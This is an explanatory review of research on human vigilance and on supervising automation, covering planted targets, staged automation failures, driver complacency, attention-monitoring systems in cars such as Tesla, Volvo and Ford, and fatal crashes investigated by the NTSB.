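A burst takes a reviewer away from real work, so Becker and colleagues tested whether single known targets scattered among the real items would work equally well. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. Each student did this once without extra displays and once with 50 of them. Half of the students saw the extra displays as one block in the middle, and half of the displays in that block contained a T. The other students saw the extra displays scattered at random,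 and every extra display contained a T. Both groups received feedback after each extra display.

Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the real displays by similar amounts without increasing false alarms. Students also took longer to decide that no target was present, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76.

The second experiment shows the method's main weakness. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 planted targets were of each letter. The more often a letter was planted, the more the students improved at finding it in the real displays. They did not improve at all at finding a letter that was never planted.

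Eye tracking in a third experiment helps explain why. Thirty-two students searched larger displays in which 80 percent of the planted targets were the same letter. Their hit rate on real targets rose from 68 to 76 percent. For about the first dozen glances, they looked more at items resembling the frequently planted letter, but they did not inspect more items before giving up. As a result, the share of target-containing displays in which they missed the target without ever looking at it fell from 18 to 13 percent. The share in which they looked straight at the target and still missed it did not change significantly.

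Becker and colleagues think the planted targets may have increased sensitivity, because false alarms stayed flat. But the data cannot rule out a looser criterion. If false alarms in the eye-tracking experiment started at 1 percent, a change in criterion large enough to explain the whole gain would raise them to only about 1.8 percent. Each student would make about one more false alarm over 120 displays without a target, which would be easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence that something other than willingness to respond changed, but they also show that the students searched better for only one kind of target.

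*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a much higher rate of artificial targets against a practical alternative, a second reader. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles any disagreement. The researchers asked whether a single reader could do as well if the time saved by dropping the second reader went to viewing images with known targets. They added roughly 70 of these images for every 100 real ones, which raised the share with a target from 4 to 44 percent. They told participants about the added images and their purpose, since nobody could hide such a scheme from radiologists.

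In the first of two experiments, participants searched for a faint T on a noisy background. The planted images made them more willing to report a target, and they spent 23 seconds on images in which they found nothing, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. The experiment gave only weak evidence that their sensitivity was better than under double reading. In the second experiment, which used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity was about the same. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

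The experiments compared planted images with two readers and a reviewer, a demanding standard, so they do not show that planted images are worse than an ordinary single reading. The value of double reading is also uncertain. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets. One encouraging result of the planted-image experiments is that the criterion shifted even though everyone knew about the images.

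### Feedback on planted and real items

Planted targets can improve detection without feedback. In their fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues gave feedback on planted targets to about half of 81 students and made the planted displays indistinguishable from real ones for the rest. Students without feedback still got better at finding the letter that made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Only those with feedback improved on the other letter, and their gain was small.

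Students who received feedback had a higher overall hit rate than those who did not, 75 percent compared with 68. The researchers suggest that feedback increased motivation, but these averages include the block without planted targets, in which neither group received feedback, so the groups may have differed in ability. A stronger reason to give feedback is that students missed about 30 percent of the planted targets when nobody pointed them out, and an unnoticed target cannot change someone's idea of how common targets are.

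Feedback on real items can have the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on their sensitivity. The shift was larger when people received feedback after every item. Caruso and colleagues explain that when nearly every item is sound, people mostly learn from feedback that they were right to report nothing. The true shift is probably smaller than the pooled average, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

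Giving reviewers feedback only on planted faults would therefore encourage them to flag more, but also confirming every correct approval might cancel the benefit. The finding also means that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how badly rarity affects people who seldom learn on the job whether they were right.

People's beliefs about the fault rate can affect how many faults they find, even when nobody plants any. Schwark and colleagues told searchers that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. The searchers became more willing to report a target and found more of the rare ones. An employer could hardly keep up this deception for long, but the result supports the view that planted targets work largely by making targets seem more common.

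Telling people where they have looked is much less useful. In six experiments, *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* found essentially no reduction in misses or search time when people were told which parts of an image they had examined. One experiment showed a benefit, but a near-exact replication did not.

### From student sessions to months of work

These effects probably run in the same direction for professionals. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity shifted their criterion. The trained sonar operators, cytologists and baggage screeners all responded to added targets much as other participants did.

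The size of the benefit in real work is less certain, partly because real faults can be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and none went below 1 percent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.1 percent. Raising a rate of 0.1 percent to 10 percent would take about 110 planted targets for every 1,000 real items, which would contain about one real fault.

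There is also little reason to expect a brief period of seeding to have a lasting effect. The effect of a burst wears off within dozens of items. At Fort Bliss, trainees who had received feedback did no better in a later session without it, and trainees who moved from 24 signals an hour to 6 kept no significant advantage. Colquhoun and Baddeley found some carry-over from practice with frequent signals, but only into a later laboratory session. An employer would have to keep planting faults for as long as the benefit was needed.

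A week of practice can reduce the decline in performance that artificial signals are meant to prevent. In Reece's first experiment, 16 students listened for slightly louder tones for 90 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Those who heard signals at a constant rate declined during each of the first three sessions, but their performance had levelled off by the fourth and fifth days. Raising the signal rate during the session prevented the decline on the early days, and practice alone seemed to have much the same effect later. The pattern is uncertain because each group had only four students, but a one-hour experiment on beginners could overstate how much artificial signals would help someone with years of experience.

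Short experiments could also make the method look more durable than it is. Students who spend an hour searching for letters have little time to get used to planted targets or learn how to tell them from real ones. They also cannot lose their job for missing one, so these experiments provide little evidence about deterrence. And they do not tell one another which items to expect, as people who work together for months can.

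## Experiments in which the automation is made to fail

In most watchkeeping experiments, people have to find every signal themselves, whereas people who supervise automation have to notice the few faults it doesn't handle correctly. To study this kind of supervision, researchers make the automation fail on purpose. A staged failure shows whether the supervisor was watching, but may also make them watch more closely afterwards.

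### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main task, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. For one group, the share of malfunctions the system caught stayed the same. For the other, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse than the second at noticing when the system missed a malfunction.

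*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment of this design in more detail. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. When the automatic system caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the system corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The constant system caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16, while the variable system alternated between those two levels. The researchers told all participants that the system was not completely reliable.

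The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group did better in each of the 11 blocks that followed. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the constant group's score stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers shut the automatic system off, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. The constant group then improved, but not to the level of the variable group.

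To explain the result, the researchers draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. A change in reliability would keep that view from becoming fixed. The frequency of failures doesn't seem to explain the result, because people who had to catch seven malfunctions that the automation missed in every block did no better than people who had to catch two. Signal detection theory would predict a difference between these groups. But if the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each constant level of reliability, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference.

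When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable, so the failures were easy to see for anyone who looked. The variable group's extra watching did not measurably harm its tracking or fuel management, which were as good as the constant group's. An employer is unlikely to make a system less reliable to keep people alert, but staged failures could vary how reliable it appears while the system stands ready to correct whatever the supervisor misses. It is unclear how far this applies to better machines, since even the more reliable system in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight.

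### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in training

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology asked whether people who experience an automation failure in training handle later ones better. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve or sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only after a mouse click and disappeared ten seconds later.

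In an experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave some trainees wrong diagnoses from an automated aid and only warned the others that the aid could fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recount in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that trainees who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not take more readings when the aid showed no fault. The training made people less complacent but did not make them safe. Across three studies with this simulation, between 20 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones.

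Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid stays silent during a fault. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. In a 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed the tenth. It later missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

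When the alarm first missed a fault, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, but in a control room that failure could be disastrous. The main benefit of staging failures may be that people experience the first one, which they handle worst, where it does no harm.

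Seventy-four percent of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. The rate was almost the same in both groups, which had also checked earlier diagnoses equally thoroughly. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who accepted it.

| Failure met in training | Readings taken while the aid showed no fault | Checking of the aid's diagnoses |
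|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | 19 a minute, compared with 14 after a warning alone | No difference |
| Wrong diagnoses | No difference | More thorough than after a warning alone |

Muir and Moray had found in an earlier experiment that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. It did not spread in the Berlin experiments, although the finding for wrong diagnoses came from an exploratory analysis. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable that distrust stayed with the function that failed, because people should trust each function as much as it deserves. But it also means that staged failures in training have to cover every function at least once. An engineer who has seen an AI agent propose a bad deletion may read its proposals more carefully, but may still not look for problems that the agent never mentions.

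### How long the lesson lasts

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether the effect of a single failure wears off. They trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and admitted to the experiment only those who passed a test. For half of the students, the automated aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. The aid then gave each student either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one.

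| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed it, with no earlier failure | Students who followed it, with one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The overall difference, 20 percent compared with 4.5 percent, is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the half-hour sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student, so the error counts provide very little evidence about whether the protection lasts even two hours.

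The students' checking is better evidence that it does. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the gap did not narrow. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as it recovered. An employer who relied on trust surveys would have concluded too early that the lesson had worn off. The experiment cannot show what happens after weeks of correct diagnoses.

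More checking would not have prevented all of these errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen, and three of them remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it would not show up in a log of mouse clicks. Only one of the five knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

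### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested the same problem in a moving car. The participants were 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front almost perfectly, at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle several seconds earlier, as they came through a curve, before the car in front hid it again.

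In the first experiment, 30 drivers supervised the car without reminders. The researchers told them little about its limits, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. The longest stretch lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver took the wheel and steered before the car braked.

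In the other two experiments the car did not brake, and the remaining 76 drivers received attention reminders. In the second experiment, 16 drivers first read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. A message appeared if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or spent most of a 12-second period looking away, and the car slowed gently if they ignored it. In the third experiment, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom. The training explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Half of these drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. A message appeared after five seconds without hands on the wheel, and a sound followed after ten.

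The reminders kept drivers looking at the road. No driver in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
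| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training session | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training session | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

None of the differences between these groups is statistically significant, but each group had so few drivers that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the training or from holding the wheel. The overall crash rate of 28 percent is too high to be explained by drivers looking away, since only about 7 percent were looking away at any moment.

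Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop." On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. The drivers who crashed had apparently given more weight to half an hour of faultless driving than to the manual and the training session.

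In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers with low trust. A third of those who crashed never took hold of the wheel, and about half never began to steer. Drivers who had to hold the wheel throughout steered no earlier than the others.

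Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to prediction, since a driver who expects the car to brake will let an obstacle loom larger before concluding that something is wrong. They cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stopped working without alerting the driver. When the car in front braked, these drivers braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had not expected their car to brake for them.

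The evidence for this explanation has gaps. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may say they trusted the car because that is the easiest excuse. Some drivers also said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and people might be less relaxed about a real car on a real road.

Attention also differed between the drivers who crashed and those who did not. In the third experiment, 38 percent of those who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of the others, although a mirror check would count as a glance away. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Several said they had not noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved, even though video showed their eyes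 pointing towards it. Wrong expectations probably explain much of the result, but some of these drivers may have looked without seeing, like the students in Berlin.

### What a reminder can and cannot change

The test-track study compares how much drivers looked at the road with and without reminders, but it cannot show how many crashes the reminders prevented. The drivers without reminders had a car that braked automatically, so none of them could crash. Those drivers also received less instruction, which may account for part of the difference between the groups.

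Reminders did help in an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite. When the car silently drifted out of its lane, drivers intervened more successfully if the system had required those who ignored visual reminders to put their hands on the wheel. This kind of check may work better for a drift than for an obstacle, because a driver who looks up and sees the car crossing a lane marking knows that the automation has already gone wrong. If there is a bag ahead, the driver must judge whether the automation is about to go wrong, and there may be no room to steer by the time the answer is obvious.

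*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also suggests that automation delays drivers' response to a hazard more than their first look at it. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later in Level 2 than in manual driving and came closer to a collision. Automation did not consistently change how soon they first looked at a hazard, and the researchers suspect that the one significant difference, for a pedestrian who never stepped out, was due to chance.

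An attention reminder indicates only that the driver seems inattentive. A warning about the obstacle would also correct the driver's belief that the car will handle the situation, and Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers would respond to it earlier. But a car can give such a warning only if it detects the obstacle, and a supervisor is most needed for the failures that the automation does not detect.

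### Knowing about failures and having met one

The researchers had told nearly everyone in these experiments that the automation could fail, but this did little for the students in Berlin who missed the first silent fault. Being able to recognise a coming failure helps more. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify the situations in which an automated car would predictably fail. When drivers could predict a failure, they changed where they looked beforehand, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when they could not. All the drivers received the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to it.

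The drivers on the Volvo track had a similar advantage. Those in the third experiment had learned that the car did not detect objects on the road before they saw one. Most steered around it, but 16 of the 60 did not, and 11 of those 16 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. They could presumably have answered a written question about garbage bags correctly, but in the seconds available, their experience of the car seems to have influenced them more than that knowledge.

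Encountering a failure changes that experience, but possibly only for the same kind of failure. Halfway through the second test-track experiment, Victor and colleagues made the car drift into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag. Drivers in the third experiment did no worse without encountering a drift (4 of 15 hit the bag), although they had received more training. The researchers suggest that the lesson may not carry over from one kind of failure to another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes. Drivers who did nothing during the drift may also have learned that the car corrects its own mistakes, because it eventually steered back into its lane.

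According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts become complacent as well as novices, simple practice does not cure it, and neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following wrong advice. The results from Berlin suggest more narrowly that practice with an aid that always works gives people more reason to trust it, while practice that includes a failure makes them check the function that failed more carefully, at least for a few hours. None of the drivers on the test track had previously seen the car fail to brake for an obstacle, so the study leaves open whether experiencing one harmless collision with a garbage bag would have prevented another collision.

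## Driver monitoring on public roads

Carmakers build attention reminders into Level 2 (partial automation) systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise. Drivers on public roads get these reminders for months, so they have time to learn what the sensors detect and how long they can ignore a warning.

### What the sensors measure

Driver monitoring relies on the hands, head and eyes because no car on the market can detect what its driver is thinking about. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel. Drivers who hold the wheel usually move it slightly, but a hand resting lightly on it may not apply enough force to register. A touch-sensitive wheel detects even a resting hand, but neither sensor shows where the driver is looking.

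In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates which of several zones the driver is looking at. It counts the driver as attentive only if that zone is the front windshield. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes this system in detail. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious accidents and recommends changes. Ford did not design the camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

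| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Turning force on the wheel | A light grip, a knee or weight that supplies the force, eyes on a phone |
| Touch-sensitive wheel | Contact with the rim | Eyes on a phone, a wandering mind |
| Camera | Direction of the head and eyes | A phone held in line with the road, eyes behind dark glasses, a wandering mind |

### From a silent icon to a lockout

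Most makers start with a mild reminder to avoid annoying or startling the driver, then add sound or vibration because a driver looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen. In a 2020 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot's first reminder was a small grey icon of two hands on a wheel, with a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly. This silent reminder could last about 15 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and Autopilot stayed off for the rest of the trip.

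BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain highways, where it uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. After the driver looks away for 5 seconds, a message appears, normally with a chime. If the driver still does not look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally, it brakes to about 6 miles per hour, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

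Slowing the car limits the harm if the driver is asleep or ill, while a lockout penalises drivers who ignore the warnings. In an earlier survey, regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more, so they have a good reason to learn how far the warnings can escalate before they are penalised.

### A month with Autopilot

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied this learning with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After about an hour and a half of training, each drove a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. The car had a driver-facing camera, but at the time Autopilot monitored attention only through the torque sensor.

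The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles. All but 72 stopped at the silent first stage. The rates below are estimates that account for differences between drivers.

| Week | Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
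| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise is 15 to 38 percent. The size of the fall is less certain, plausibly anywhere from 23 to 83 percent, because escalations were rare.

The torque sensor often failed to detect drivers' hands on the wheel. In about half of the first-stage reminders for which the video was clear enough to judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences that the researchers could judge.

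The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time. While the reminder was showing, that fell to 56 percent, and the share of time they spent looking at the central screen, where the icon appeared, rose from 12 to 32 percent. Their eyes returned to the road afterwards, but a check on drivers' hands can briefly make them watch the road less.

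### Why fewer escalations can mean learned timing

Counting escalations shows how promptly drivers respond to the car's reminders, which can improve while their attention to the road gets worse. For example, two drivers might each spend ten minutes of a trip reading a phone. One ignores the flashing blue light until the car starts beeping, and builds up several escalations. The other glances up whenever the light flashes, nudges the wheel with a knee and goes back to the phone. The second driver has many first-stage reminders and no escalations, but has watched the road hardly any more than the first.

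The Tesla study contains signs of this. When their hands were off the wheel, drivers took about 2.8 seconds to respond to a reminder in both the first and fourth weeks. But by the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

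Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the timing of the sequence. The drivers probably learned that the first stage carried no penalty and used the flashing light as their cue to nudge the wheel. If they had learned exactly when each reminder would begin, they could have nudged the wheel just beforehand, and first-stage reminders would have become rarer. Growing trust in Autopilot could also explain part of the change, since drivers who trusted it more would have let go of the wheel more often whether or not they understood the reminders.

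This behaviour may still be safer than ignoring the car for half a minute at a time. Other research links longer glances away from the road to a higher risk of crashing, and Mueller and colleagues take the fall in escalations as evidence that reminders can improve behaviour. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) warns that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are worth little. The study cannot settle the matter because the researchers analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. They did not measure how much drivers looked away over a whole trip, and they had no comparison group without reminders.

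The evidence on lockouts is weaker still. Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout effective deterrents because lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds on at least one occasion, so they may not have understood the penalty.

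### A month with Pilot Assist

The other IIHS and MIT study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers recorded how often drivers did things that needed their hands and usually their eyes, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the car's screen. They counted only highway driving above 25 miles per hour.

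Volvo dealers changed the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Ten drove before either update. Ten drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering on in more places. Nine drove after the second, which made the reminders more insistent, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that became more urgent.

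| Group | Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 12% and 17% | 6% and 19% | 1.0 |
| After the steering update | 13% and 10% | 7% and 25% | 0.6 |
| After both updates | 15% and 19% | 32% and 34% | 7.9 |

The widely quoted finding that Volvo drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time applies only to the nine drivers in the last group while they were using Pilot Assist. IIHS also states in its summary that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but for the first two groups this was true only in the second half of the month. In the first half, they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, perhaps because they did not yet trust it.

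The later increase in those groups is based on very little driving. In the second half of the month, the first group used Pilot Assist for about an hour and the second group for just over half an hour, so one long meal eaten while driving could have noticeably affected the result.

There is much more driving data for the last group, which was the most distracted despite having the most insistent reminders. This does not show that the reminders increased distraction. The researchers had recruited these nine people for how far they drove on highways, and their training had emphasised the benefits of the automation more than its limits. They also used the automation far more than the other groups did.

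The same group shows why hands on the wheel are a poor guide to attention. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers had both hands off the wheel no more than 2 percent of the time, yet they were doing something other than driving for about a third of it. Their hands-off spells in the second half of the month averaged 4 seconds, compared with 11 seconds in the group that drove before either update. Volvo representatives told the researchers that they would expect shorter spells after the updates, which also let drivers steer more without switching the automation off. The new reminders may therefore have worked as Volvo intended without making drivers pay more attention.

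### Weights, dolls and photographs

Some drivers deliberately defeat the sensors. A weight on one side of the steering wheel applies a constant turning force, which a torque sensor registers as a hand. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues in which Tesla owners described bypassing the sensors to avoid reminders. IIHS now tests whether a weight on the wheel can defeat a car's driver monitoring.

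Drivers hardly needed to trick the attention check in early versions of Autopilot, because it allowed long periods without detected force on the wheel. Before a Tesla hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the car had detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

Tesla has since added a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head, and drivers have found ways around it too. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners fool the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes people posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while using Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is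 Tesla's more capable system, which can change lanes and obey traffic signals but still requires supervision.

NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people who film themselves are not typical drivers and may be acting. One owner who said he sleeps while the car drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." His explanation fits the laboratory evidence that people check reliable automation less, although deliberately going to sleep goes well beyond complacency.

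In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US Congress, asked the government whether Tesla's camera still works when a driver covers the lens or wears sunglasses. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers the car has identified as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". Following this advice may make a tired driver less likely to drift out of the lane, but it also means a drowsy person must supervise automation, which is hard even for someone who is wide awake.

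Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The company has said Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and its manual makes the driver responsible.

### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on American roads, to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had concluded that the existing checks might not prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. Its software update made the visual alerts more prominent and suspended drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

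In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had still crashed. Tesla had told the agency that part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Even a good check would not prevent every crash, so these crashes do not prove that the recall failed. But a safeguard that drivers can switch off is least likely to protect those who want to avoid it.

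The drivers in the Tesla study used software from before the recall, so the month-long results do not show how people respond to the newer alerts or the camera.

### Two fatal crashes with a camera watching

Cameras avoid the most obvious weakness of torque sensors, which a driver can satisfy just by resting a hand on the wheel. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of the two an improvement on torque sensing alone. But neither month-long study included a camera-based system, so they provide no direct comparison. In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, camera-based reminders kept drivers looking at the road, but more than a quarter still hit the obstacle.

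Two crashes in 2024 show how a camera can fail on real roads. In each, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles per hour. The crashes killed three people in the other vehicles. Both times, a car ahead had swerved around the stopped traffic moments earlier, much as on the test track, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

The driver in the San Antonio crash was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset its 5-second timer. Under that rule, a driver could look away for about 96 percent of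 the time without receiving a reminder.

A stricter timer might not have saved the Honda driver who died. The Ford driver received reminders 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. They may have brought his eyes back to the road, but he was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second reminder, and he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

The driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk, may also have been affected by cannabis, and was driving 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone. The software recorded her as looking at the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. But a camera image showed part of a rectangular object in her hand near the top of the steering wheel, and investigators concluded she was probably using a phone.

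The investigators then put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone on top of the wheel. The software consistently recorded him as looking at the road. Poor accuracy was probably not the main problem, because the software correctly recognised when he looked just below the windshield. The camera faced the driver and could not detect an object between the wheel and the windshield.

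Attention mattered so much in these crashes because the car was unlikely to stop by itself. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that this avoids sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for stopped cars. The owner's manual did not mention the restriction. Ford would not have expected automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to respond in these conditions either.

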